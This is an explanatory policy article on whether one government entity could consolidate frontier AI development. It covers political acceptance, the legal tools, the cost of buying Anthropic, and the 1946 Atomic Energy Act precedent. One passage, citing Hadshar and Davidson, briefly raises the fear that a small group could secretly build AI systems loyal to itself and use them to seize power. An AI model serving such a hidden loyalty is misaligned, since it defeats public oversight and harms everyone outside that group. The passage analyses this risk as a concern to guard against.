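# Public backlash and political feasibility of consolidating AI development under one government entity

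## What consolidating AI under one government entity would mean

Private companies build the world's most capable AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, which AI policy writers call frontier developers. They compete with each other and with Chinese firms. Consolidation would end that competition within a country. One government entity would direct the most advanced development and absorb or bar rival efforts. This single national project might be a state agency, a state-owned company or a contractor under state direction. Most proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or beat people at every kind of mental work, or still more capable systems, called superintelligence.

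As of December 2026, no government runs such a project. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reported in mid-2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government had formally nationalized its leading developers, though both were increasing their control. Beijing can steer companies through procurement, model registration and the allocation of computing power, so it has less reason to seize them.

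According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in the Silicon Valley AI scene had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, a reference to the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

### A ladder of state control

Most of what governments have done to AI companies falls well short of consolidation. These measures differ in what governments take and from whom.

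| Step | What the state does | Who loses what |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | Pays for research, chips or power through contracts, loans and grants | Taxpayers carry cost and risk; companies keep control but come to depend on the money |
| Minority equity stake | Holds part of a company's stock | Other shareholders own less of the company; executives lose some say if the state's shares carry votes |
| Compelled contracts | Orders a company to take government work and do it first | Managers lose the right to turn a customer away; other customers wait |
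| Soft nationalization | Adds licences, security rules, board seats or control over releases | Managers lose decisions about what to train, release and sell; staff lose some freedom to publish and travel |
| Full nationalization | Takes ownership | Shareholders lose the company in return for whatever the state pays; employees lose the prospect of gains on their stock |
| Single national project, rivals barred | Directs all frontier development and shuts everyone else out | Competitors lose the right to work at the frontier, researchers lose any other employer there, and customers lose a second supplier |

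Support for the arrangement in one row is easily mistaken for support for another. Someone who likes the public owning 5% of OpenAI may not want Google to stop training large models, and a company that welcomes a defence contract may go to court over a takeover.

A government equity stake can also benefit the company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, noted that OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government 5%, and that Washington already held a stake in the chipmaker Intel. Kalash suggested small non-voting stakes or warrants (rights to buy stock later at a set price), and thought they might give AI companies more public legitimacy. A large stake with voting rights is a very different proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, to a public fund with votes and board seats. Daily Maverick's *Crossed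 Wires* (2026) reported that a pro-technology podcast's panel dismissed 50% as a non-starter, then settled on 5–10% as a reasonable price for doing business in America.

Kalash also wrote that the nationalization of AI has already begun, if the term includes government stakes, subsidies and procurement. That definition is too broad to be useful here, because a company in which the state is a small, passive shareholder still chooses its own products, hires whom it likes and competes with other companies.

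"Soft nationalization" is a better name for the middle of the ladder. In *Soft Nationalization*, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, Cheng and Katzke (2024) predicted that national-security worries would push the US government to take control of frontier developers gradually. It might begin by asking for reports on large training runs, then place inspectors in the companies, require security clearances for key researchers, issue permits for large amounts of computing power, and take seats on boards. They thought this more realistic than a new Manhattan Project, which they considered unlikely. One early takeaway offered in the discussion under *Soft Nationalization* was that owning frontier AI is different from controlling it. It is unclear where soft nationalization begins, since many industries have inspectors and licences without being called nationalized.

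According to The Cairo Review, the United States is already some way into this process. It predicts that the government will first want to see what companies are building, then want a say over which models they may train and release, and then seek direct integration with defence and intelligence work. Formal ownership would become a serious option only if all that failed, or after a crisis.

Some writers have called for outright government ownership, but they disagree about how much to pay. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* argued for turning the two companies into democratically controlled national laboratories if investors gave up on them. Journalist Spencer Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) proposed acting without waiting for that and sending the owners off with "$20 and bus fare". The price matters a great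 deal because Daily Maverick put the combined value of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX at close to $4 trillion in June 2026. Taking over OpenAI and Anthropic would still not consolidate AI development under one government entity, because Google would continue its own work.

### What the main proposals would do with existing companies

Leopold Aschenbrenner did the most to bring the idea to a wide audience. He lost his job as a researcher at OpenAI in April 2024 and, as The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* recounts, launched an AGI investment fund alongside a 165-page essay series. One chapter, Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, but he plainly also thought the project necessary, because he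 did not trust start-ups to protect their models from Chinese spies or their chief executives to control what he compared to a nuclear arsenal.

In his scenario, AI companies survive, but the leading ones "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), perhaps through a joint venture with the big cloud providers and the government. He expected their relationship with the Pentagon to resemble that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin, and said literal nationalization was possible but unnecessary. Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars, and he suggested that the Senate confirm the key officials. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, where they could expect extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". The government would keep control of military uses, and the companies could return to selling civilian products once the dangerous period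 had passed. Shareholders might therefore do fairly well out of The Project, but executives would lose control of the technology and researchers would lose much of their ordinary freedom.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made the same wartime comparison five months later. The top recommendation in its report of 19 November 2024 was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The proposed measures are more modest than the name suggests. Congress would provide long-term contracts and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI projects a "DX" rating, which, according to The Decoder, marks programmes of the highest national priority. Suppliers would have to serve those projects first. The plan would not merge companies or bar anyone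 from competing. On the ladder, it amounts to funding with some compelled priority, and its supporters need not favour a single national project.

It is unclear how much weight the recommendation deserves. Hyperdimensional's *Questions unasked and unanswered* observed that the passage reads like an insertion, and that "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" seem to appear nowhere else in the 800-page report.

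*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most direct treatment of full consolidation. It assumes that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its direct control, and proposes ways to make that less dangerous, without taking a position on whether it is likely or wise. Several of the proposals would also affect who could accept the project. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal power to approve or reject the training of new models. Staff would get a protected channel for dissent and could trigger a pause in an emergency. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests that the government might not need to buy or seize existing companies, because it could leave them without the chips for frontier work.

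Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described a cooperative version, a partnership led by the United States with allied governments and the major AI and chip companies as members. It would start with a pilot cluster, train a frontier model on it, and scale up if that went well. Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter programme, in which Lockheed Martin leads, allies contribute funding, and the United States gets first access. That programme is notorious for running late and over budget. Belfield expected the US government to make the partnership's final decisions. Companies could profit from its models. In a late phase, private and national projects would merge into it, reducing Western frontier efforts "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

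Belfield compared this partnership with a private project and a purely national one on seven properties. He ranked it first on legitimacy, meaning he thought people would most readily accept it as fair, but last on feasibility. It also came first on safety and three other properties, and second on security. These rankings are his own judgment, not based on a survey or measurement.

### Monopoly through chips

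Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialized chips. Belfield estimated that a training run on the scale possible by 2030 would need the equivalent of tens of millions of Nvidia H100s and as much electricity as the largest nuclear power plants produce. Very few firms can make such chips because many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies. Whoever controls the sale of the newest generation can therefore decide who is able to compete.

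In Belfield's plan, the partnership commits in advance to buy the next generation of chips. Chipmakers sell to it preferentially at first, and later perhaps exclusively, for a set period. When the partnership moves on to newer chips, the old ones go to licensed companies, which can train smaller models or build products on top of the partnership's. Belfield stressed that the process would not involve "banning" private developers. It also leaves the ownership of companies unchanged, but a company that cannot get the chips can no longer compete, which will matter to its investors.

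The squeeze would take time because developers would keep the data centres they already had. Belfield conceded that much better algorithms, or advances in training across scattered sites, would weaken the scheme by opening a cheaper route to frontier models.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the legal tool that comes up most often. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the Act's three surviving titles. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and prioritize them over other work when he judges this "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". Title III provides loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers definitions and voluntary agreements with industry. Taxpayers for Common Sense notes that the original Act also included a power to requisition property, which Congress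 allowed to expire in 1953.

Whether Title I of the Defense Production Act could support a chip monopoly depends partly on how broadly it is read. Hastings-Woodhouse thought a literal reading of its wording on controlling the distribution of materials, services and facilities might allow a de facto ban on frontier training outside the government project, but warned that lawyers and officials might not agree, especially if Congress or the courts had not approved. Belfield read the Act more narrowly, as a way to give government orders priority. A large enough order could make the two readings similar in effect, because a chipmaker that must fill it first may have nothing left to sell that year, but someone would have to pay for the order. The president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met without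 serious disruption to the civilian market. Advanced chips would probably pass as scarce, but it would be harder to show that national defence required nearly all of them.

### Who has to accept it, and for how long

Political feasibility has two parts, adoption and survival, which can depend on different people. A measure is adopted when it takes effect, and it survives if it stays in force and keeps working while opponents try to undo it.

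A president might start much of the consolidation without Congress, using Title I of the Defense Production Act and existing budgets. Congress becomes involved once the project needs a lot of money, and it also decides whether the Act's powers continue. The Act has had an expiry clause from the beginning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and at least two recent lapses, the latest in October and November 2025. The next expiry date was 30 September 2026. President Trump was still invoking the Act for oil production on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*.

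In April 2026, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would renew the Act for five years but limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. The bill would not rule out a compute monopoly, because a president could declare an emergency over AI, but the president would have to do so openly and defend the decision.

Voters rarely decide a measure like consolidation directly, but they elect the legislators who fund it and the next president, who may not want it. For example, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results with the government, a far lighter demand than consolidation. His successor's administration revoked it in January 2025.

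Companies can sue to block consolidation, and the delay alone may make a lawsuit worthwhile when a rival project needs chips this year. Belfield expected strong legal and political opposition to expropriation, and thought the stock market would also restrain the government. Technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, and much of their price rests on hopes for AI, so taking those hopes away would hurt people well beyond Silicon Valley. Not all company leaders oppose consolidation in principle. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early 2026 that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, but added that this did not seem very likely on the current trajectory, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. A company may also want government business but refuse some of its terms, as Anthropic did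 that year in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses.

Even if Congress and the courts approved consolidation, the government could still lose the researchers and engineers who know how to build the models. Belfield described what state-level security could mean for them: cramped, windowless rooms, no personal devices, questions about their finances and sex lives, having to get permission to travel abroad, and, at many sites, a ban on foreign citizens. He thought this would severely hurt recruitment and retention and slow the research.

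## Theories of who accepts and who resists state control

Executives, legislators, presidents and voters would have different interests and different means of stopping consolidation, and no single theory covers them all. Four older theories, none about AI, together cover most of the subject, and each yields a prediction that can be tested against historical cases and opinion polls.

### Four predictions

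The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group with a lot at stake will usually out-organize a large group whose members each have little at stake. People in the large group get the benefit whether or not they help to win it, so most leave the work to others. Anthropic's ownership shows how lopsided the stakes can be. When the company sold shares to the public in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his six co-founders together held stock worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The founders would fight very hard over that sum, but divided among some 340 million Americans it comes to about $440 each, and hardly anyone would spend a month lobbying Congress for that.

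The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) that a measure's political prospects depend largely on who gains and who loses. A measure that hurts a few people badly and helps everyone else a little tends to fail unless a politician or campaigner rouses the public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety in the 1960s. When a few people gain a lot and everyone else loses a little, the few push for the measure and hardly anybody objects. Consolidation could fit either pattern, depending on compensation. An unpaid seizure puts the loss on the owners, while a generous buyout spreads it over all taxpayers. Wilson's theory suggests that owners would fight takeovers that underpay them and mostly go along with those that pay well, while competitors whom the state shuts out without compensation would fight both.

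*Veto Players* (George Tsebelis, 2002) examines whose agreement a policy change requires. These people or bodies are called veto players, and for an American law they include the president, the House and the Senate. Suppose present policy is at 3 on a scale from 0 (no state control of AI) to 10 (a single national project), and the president wants 8, the House 7 and the Senate 4. The Senate would reject anything above 5, because it would be further from 4 than present policy is. The new law can therefore go no higher than 5, although the president and the House want much more.

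Everyone whose agreement is needed to pass a law must also agree to repeal it, so a law is hard to undo once it has passed. A president can issue an executive order without that agreement, and the next president can revoke it the same way. If Tsebelis is right, consolidation by statute should be rare but durable, while consolidation by executive action should be easier but shorter-lived. Divided government, which the United States will have from January 2027, makes passing a statute even harder.

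Crises can move all these positions at once. In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs traced the growth of American government through two world wars and the Depression. In each emergency the public demanded action, and officials acquired powers they could not have gained in ordinary times. When the emergency ended, they gave up many of those powers but not all, so government stayed larger than before. Higgs also argued that governments in a crisis prefer commandeering things to buying them, because voters notice taxes more than they notice orders to companies. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War measure that remained in force in reduced form after the war, fits this pattern fairly well.

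The prediction for AI is that a shock would make state control much easier to adopt, and that some of that control would outlast the shock. This is hard to test because government was also growing in peacetime, so one has to guess how large it would have become without the crisis.

In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), the psychologist Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich had people rate 25 technologies and activities. When people knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge of it saw smaller risks and larger benefits. Trust was unrelated to the ratings of hazards people knew a lot about. Siegrist attributed this trust largely to a feeling that the people in charge share one's values. Most voters know little about how frontier models work, so their support for a state AI project should depend more on which body would run it and who is president than on what they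 know about AI.

However, people's attitudes to a technology may also partly shape their trust in whoever controls it. Wouter Poortinga and Nick Pidgeon (2005), studying genetically modified food in Britain, found signs that people's general attitude to the food shaped their trust in its regulators. Similarly, someone who already hates AI may distrust whoever is in charge of it. A poll that finds a correlation between trust and support cannot show which causes the other, but an experiment that changes only the named body could.

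### Why Convergence Analysis expected less than consolidation

Cheng and Katzke, whose essay for Convergence Analysis predicted gradual soft nationalization, doubted that the US government would fully nationalize AI. American policymakers mostly credit private competition with the country's lead in AI and would fear losing it. Since the 1980s Washington has tended to leave industries to the market, so a takeover would require a large change of ideology. The industry is also much bigger than any the government has nationalized. They counted more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants in 2024. At companies such as Google and Meta, AI research is so tied up with the rest of the business that the government could not easily remove it. They expected massive legal and political resistance.

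Olson's and Tsebelis's theories would predict much of this. The more original reason, and probably the strongest, is that the government could get most of what it wants without owning anything. Inspectors, permits and security clearances would address most national-security concerns, so the government would have less reason to confront opponents.

Cheng and Katzke imagine one full takeover in a scenario set in 2035, which also appears in the *Soft Nationalization* thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. The government buys a biotech start-up whose AI can design extremely lethal viruses, and pays shareholders the current valuation. But a start-up is cheap and has few allies in Congress, so the scenario is weak evidence of how Google would respond to a takeover.

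One reader of the essay replied that its reasons treat AI as a normal technology. The reader argued that if the government became very concerned about superintelligence, it would find a way past the economic and legal obstacles, and the result would be full nationalization or something practically the same. A co-author answered that even very fast progress would probably not take politicians from ordinary regulation to total nationalization within a couple of months. He expected government involvement to grow over two to five years, with officials trying softer measures first and going further if those failed.

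Higgs's history suggests that obstacles to consolidation can fall quickly in an emergency, but a frightened government would not necessarily choose to consolidate. Officials tend to use the powers and agencies they already have, and no federal agency is ready to run a frontier lab. A president could restrict a model's release or send in inspectors much sooner than merge three companies. Consolidation becomes more likely if the shock comes after those measures are in place and have visibly failed.

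Some forms of control might also give the public little to react to. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* accepted that nationalizing the labs is too clumsy, but pointed out that governments have informal as well as official power. Another reader of Cheng and Katzke wondered whether unannounced pressure could give the government as much say over a lab as ownership would. The companies would know about such pressure and could resist it, but voters might not know about it.

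The name given to state control may also affect who accepts it. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread suggested that some people who would accept monitoring and oversight would become more sceptical if they heard it called "soft nationalisation". A split-sample experiment, in which random halves of a sample see different wordings, could test this.

### What Anthropic would cost

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". *The Takings Clause of the Constitution* (Vann, 2023) explains that the Supreme Court reads the clause as also confirming that the government may take property if it pays. Judges rarely question whether a use is public. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), five of the nine justices let a city take private land and transfer it to another private owner for economic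 development. An AI company would therefore probably fail if it argued that a national AI project is not a public use.

Compensation normally means fair market value, and the Takings Clause covers intangible property such as contract rights as well as land, according to Justia's *Just Compensation*. Taking half of a company's stock would therefore require payment too. The law professor Ilya Somin argued in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026) that calling the taking a tax would not remove this requirement, because if it did, the government could take anyone's house the same way.

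The Takings Clause is more useful for getting compensation than for stopping a takeover. Owners who claim the federal government has taken their property generally sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which, as Vann noted, can award money but does not usually order the government to stop. A company that wanted to keep its independence would have to show that the government had no authority to act, as the steel companies did in 1952.

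Anthropic is a convenient example because its shares now have a market price. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reported that the shares closed their first day, 19 November 2026, at $97.17. This valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, including stock options and restricted shares promised to employees, which works out to about 18 billion shares. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Shares Climb 4.1%* reported that the price had risen to $126.00 by 4 December. At that price, 18 billion shares cost about $2.27 trillion.

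Not counting the promised stock, the company was worth about $1.3 trillion at the first close, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), and about $1.66 trillion on 4 December, according to the German investor page *Anthropic Aktie* (2026). The Business Times' *US posts US$1.99 trillion budget gap for 2026 on spending rise* (2026) reported federal spending of $7.4 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026. The table shows the bill on three dates, including the day of the lowest price so far. That price comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*.

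| Date in 2026 | Share price | Value of outstanding shares | Value including promised employee stock | Second value as a share of annual federal spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | about $1.3 trillion | $1.75 trillion | 24% |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | about $0.97 trillion | $1.33 trillion | 18% |
| 4 December, close | $126.00 | $1.66 trillion | $2.27 trillion | 31% |

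The government would probably owe something between the two values. The larger is a little too high because employees have to pay to exercise their options. The smaller leaves out roughly $600 billion of stock that employees expect to receive. The government might try to cancel those awards, but that would take a fortune from the people the project needs. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard treats tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that nobody has written down, as one of the main difficulties in taking over a lab. Researchers can leave with it the day after the sale.

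At $2.27 trillion, the purchase would cost more than the 2026 federal deficit ($1.99 trillion) and more than a year of Social Security ($1.67 trillion). Comparing it with annual spending is somewhat unfair, because the government would pay once and then own the company. If it borrowed the money at an assumed 5%, it would pay about $113 billion a year in interest, on top of the $1.05 trillion in net interest it already pays. It would also take on nearly $900 billion in commitments to buy computing power, along with a business whose revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter.

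The United States could afford to buy Anthropic if it badly wanted to, so Cheng and Katzke's view that buying companies of this size is financially implausible seems too strong for a single company in an emergency. But consolidation would involve more than one company. OpenAI has reportedly sought funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would bring the price of the two to about $3.5 trillion, or nearly half of annual federal spending. That total excludes Google.

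Timing the purchase would also be awkward. The price of Anthropic changed by about $940 billion between 25 November and 4 December, so Congress could approve the money one week and find it hundreds of billions of dollars short the next. A crash would make the purchase much cheaper and leave the owners with less to defend. Schneier on Security wanted the government to step in under roughly those conditions.

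### The attraction of cheaper control

Regulating companies usually costs the Treasury much less than taking ownership of them. In an 1871 decision that Vann described, the Supreme Court required compensation for the "direct appropriation" of property but not for indirect losses from lawful government action. The Court later accepted that a regulation can itself amount to a taking. Under *Penn Central* (1978), judges usually weigh the size of the owner's loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the kind of action the government took. Owners often lose these cases. A licensing requirement for large training runs might destroy much of Anthropic's value without obliging the government to pay compensation.

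A government could also bargain for control, using regulatory pressure or subsidies to obtain shares in AI companies. Somin thought this would face legal objections too, but would be less obviously unconstitutional than confiscation. The government could instead use the Defense Production Act, though LawAI noted that the act's powers of compulsion were designed for steel mills and tank factories and are an awkward fit for a dispute over AI safety guardrails.

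These methods carry legal risk. When California required AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, Elon Musk's company xAI sued, claiming that the state was taking its trade secrets without compensation. Lawfare reported that a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that the law threatened any secrets, and that xAI appealed. A company that sues over a disclosure rule would surely sue over an order to stop training models.

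Higgs's point about hidden costs suggests that governments will nonetheless prefer uncompensated rules, since no one has to vote for a $2 trillion purchase. These rules save the government money by leaving shareholders with the loss, which gives them a strong reason to keep fighting, whereas full payment would give them a reason to accept a takeover. A government that avoids the purchase may therefore face years of lawsuits and lobbying.

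### Fear of concentrated power

Money would not satisfy people who object to anyone having a monopoly over advanced AI. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) gives the most careful version of that objection. If one project absorbed its rivals, fewer outsiders would have the expertise and motive to expose any wrongdoing in it. The project would also face less pressure to sell its best systems to the public, so its lead in capability over everyone else would grow. And it would probably become closely tied to the White House, since a president can pay more attention to one project than to five.

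At the extreme, Hadshar and Davidson feared a coup by a small group that might control AI systems nobody else could match, or secretly build them to be loyal to itself. Checks and balances could reduce the danger, and the government could let many companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. But a powerful project could drop these policies, whereas a company with competitors has to keep serving customers to survive.

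Their best guess was that centralization would be bad on balance, but they called the question very unclear and listed ways they might be wrong. The best case for a single project starts from that list. Perhaps only one heavily guarded project can stop foreign spies from stealing the models, and perhaps regulation will never stop private companies from cutting corners on safety as they race each other. If such failures could kill millions of people, some loss of pluralism might be justified. Even without consolidation, power might also end up with a few unelected executives.

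Hadshar and Davidson doubted that the market would shrink to one developer by itself. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and still cover their costs. This matters for acceptance because people who expect a monopoly anyway have less reason to object to a public one.

Which fear is stronger will probably depend on who holds office. Somin advised Sanders's progressive supporters to ask whether they wanted someone like Trump to control the AI industry. A conservative could ask the same about the next Democratic president. If Siegrist is right about trust, many people will change their minds about a national project when the presidency changes parties. That would be a serious problem for a project that has to last a decade.

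Adam Thierer also objected to much smaller steps in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He rejected both "hard" nationalization, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" nationalization, meaning equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships. This is a narrower use of the word than Cheng and Katzke's. He argued that officials would start choosing which companies and designs to support, that companies would put their effort into pleasing officials, and that America would lose the openness to new firms that put it ahead of other countries. He added that officials could press companies to change what their models tell people, much as the head of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened broadcasters over their coverage.

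Thierer's history supports some of these points better than others. The economist Alfred Kahn, whom President Carter put on the board that regulated airline fares and routes, found it so protective of existing airlines that he helped abolish it. That is good evidence about an agency that limits competition, and it would apply to a single national project, but it is weak evidence about a passive 5% stake in a company that still has to compete. The R Street Institute essay has a better example against small stakes in US Steel, where the Trump administration used special rights in the company to keep an unprofitable Illinois plant open. A stake with special rights can evidently give the state considerable influence even if it owns very little of the company.

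The essay is also evidence of where resistance would come from. Thierer quoted David Sacks, whom he described as President Trump's AI czar, warning that nationalization would speed up the merger of corporations and government. Someone in Sacks's position has no formal veto, but a president who wanted a national project would need such people to carry it out. Thierer's alternatives were broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulations, so opponents of state ownership do not necessarily oppose every rule for AI.

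### Does dependence on AI make consolidation harder?

Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asked how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development if they later wanted to. One way is that people come to depend on AI as it spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, which makes a halt more disruptive and the disruption easier to see. Investors have already paid for data centres on the assumption that progress will continue, and some users may grow attached to AI companions. Barnett also expected AI companies to gain political influence and lobby against restraint, perhaps using their own systems to sway public opinion. He thought company influence could be reversed, but that widespread dependence would be difficult to undo.

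Only part of Barnett's argument about restraint applies to a national project. A halt denies everyone the next generation of models, but a national project would keep building them. A business that runs on Claude may not care who owns Anthropic if the service stays good and the price reasonable. Users could reasonably object if the project kept its best systems for the military or let its commercial products fall behind, which is the loss of access that Hadshar and Davidson feared. Barnett recommended that a restraint regime let people keep using existing models, partly to lower the political cost. The same promise would help a national project, but it would have to cover future models to reassure customers for long.

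Dependence on AI could help the case for public control. People who cannot do without a service may not want a few private companies to control it, and many countries run water or electricity publicly for similar reasons. Barnett himself noted that job losses and misuse could offset public enthusiasm for AI.

His point about investors and company influence applies more fully here, because consolidation threatens investors' returns even if AI progress continues. Anthropic's listing has also increased the number of people who could lose money. One research firm estimated that index funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of 2026, which puts the stock into ordinary people's savings. Olson's reasoning suggests that these small investors would not organize, but Anthropic's lobbyists could now claim to speak for them.

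## Atomic energy: state monopolies in the United States and France

Congress made atomic energy a government monopoly in 1946. For the next eight years no American company could own a power reactor, and making plutonium without federal authority was a crime. This is probably the closest American precedent for consolidating AI development under the government. There were hardly any private owners to put up the hard fight that Olson's and Wilson's theories would predict. Most of the resistance came from scientists, who objected much more to army control than to state control.

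### A project without public consent

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them, and most of Congress, did not know what it was making. In 1944 the War Department told a few congressional leaders, who got it funded under vague budget headings. Voters had never heard of the project, so its success is not evidence that they would have agreed to it.

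Few people had much to lose, and those who did had little chance to object. No competitor had to shut down, and DuPont built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, Washington, for its costs plus a one-dollar fee. Thousands of people at Hanford and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, had to leave their land, often within weeks. They could contest the price in court, and some Hanford farmers won, but they could not keep their farms.

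When the bombing of Hiroshima revealed the project in August 1945, the government already owned the plants, the material and most of the know-how. In Tsebelis's terms, the status quo was close to a full state monopoly. Anyone who wanted private companies in the field would have to get a law through Congress.

### Scientists against the May-Johnson bill

Two War Department lawyers, Kenneth Royall and William Marbury, drafted a bill for the peacetime control of atomic energy in the summer of 1945. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the army endorsed the bill and helped write it. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson sponsored it, and May introduced it in the House on 3 October.

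The May-Johnson bill would have given a part-time commission power to acquire property, run plants, do research and regulate every form of atomic energy. The drafters wanted experts in charge, with as little political interference as possible, so they limited the president's power to remove commissioners. A full-time administrator and a deputy would have done the daily work, and serving military officers could have held both posts. Anyone who broke the security rules would have faced up to ten years in prison. May's committee held its hearing on 9 October, less than a week after he introduced the bill, and took testimony from the officials who had run the wartime programme.

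Many of the scientists who had built the bomb were appalled. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they had tolerated military control during the war but found it unacceptable in peacetime, when they expected to discuss their work freely again. The prison terms also frightened them, since a physicist could easily be unsure which of his ideas were secret. They also suspected that a full-time general would easily outmaneuver part-time commissioners.

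The scientists were divided over the bill. Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and, with some misgivings, Robert Oppenheimer thought it acceptable. These senior scientists had worked closely with the army and wanted a law quickly. Opposition was strongest at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, and its best-known spokesmen were Leo Szilard and Harold Urey.

The scientists had almost no experience of politics, but they learned fast. TIME's *The Atomic Age* described them rushing from their laboratories to write and talk to members of Congress and complain to the press. Some even discussed breaking the army's security rules to force a confrontation. Others testified before congressional committees, including Urey, who according to TIME favoured a worldwide ban on making atomic weapons. Groups at the different laboratories formed a federation, which became the Federation of American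 Scientists in January 1946.

After a flood of protests, the House Military Affairs Committee began rewriting the bill. Arthur Vandenberg used a procedural manoeuvre to delay it in the Senate. President Truman then withdrew his support, according to a history by the Y-12 National Security Complex, the weapons plant at Oak Ridge. The War Department had lost within about three months.

A few thousand people with little money had beaten the army at the height of its prestige. They won partly because legislators had no party line on atomic energy, understood little about it, and needed the scientists to explain it. The scientists could also return to universities, which wanted them back, and an atomic monopoly would have been of little use without physicists. Olson's theory allows for a small group that organizes well, but these people were defending their freedom to work and publish rather than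 a financial interest. AI company staff have similar knowledge, and some have also protested in public, but they often own a great deal of stock.

TIME wrote that some of the scientists considered nationalizing atomic research a fatal error. Yet most of the movement later supported a bill that required government ownership more firmly than May-Johnson had. They could accept a state monopoly as long as civilians ran it and researchers could talk to each other.

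### Civilians, soldiers and spies

Senator Brien McMahon, a first-term Democrat from Connecticut, introduced that bill on 20 December 1945. It provided for five full-time commissioners, with no exemption for serving military officers. McMahon presented the choice as one between civilian and military control. This was a little unfair to the May-Johnson bill, which also put a commission above the administrator, but very effective because Americans had long distrusted standing armies.

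Truman (1946) took the same side in a letter to McMahon on 1 February, saying that the commission should be exclusively civilian. General Leslie Groves, who had led the Manhattan Project, opposed the bill because he thought its security provisions were too weak.

The scientists had much less success on secrecy. TIME's *The Congress* reported that the senators on McMahon's committee argued for five months over whether civilians or soldiers should guard the atomic secret, but agreed from the start that America should keep it. Scientists kept telling them that there was no real secret because the physics was known everywhere.

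On 16 February 1946 news broke that Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet cipher clerk, had defected in Canada and exposed a spy ring. Groves told the senators in a closed session that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed information about the project to Soviet agents. The committee then toughened the bill. The section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information", and it made practically everything about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone thought of it. The rule is still in force eighty years later, which fits Higgs's account of crises fairly well.

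The spy scare also helped the military. In March, Vandenberg got the committee to approve a board of officers that could review anything it considered relevant to defence. The scientists and their allies campaigned against this, and he accepted a narrower version. The final Vandenberg amendment created a Military Liaison Committee, which the civilian commissioners had to consult on military applications. Its officers had no vote, but if the committee disagreed with the commissioners, it could appeal through the secretaries of war and the navy to the president.

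The Senate passed the bill by a unanimous voice vote on 1 June 1946. The House passed it by 265 to 79 on 20 July, after adding a military member to the commission. TIME reported that Vandenberg and the other senators refused to accept this change in conference, and the House dropped it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. The physicist Wendell Furry, who had lobbied on behalf of a group of Cambridge scientists, called the revised bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

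### What the government monopolized

The new Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's plants and staff on 1 January 1947. Its monopoly had four parts, which Congress relaxed to different degrees eight years later.

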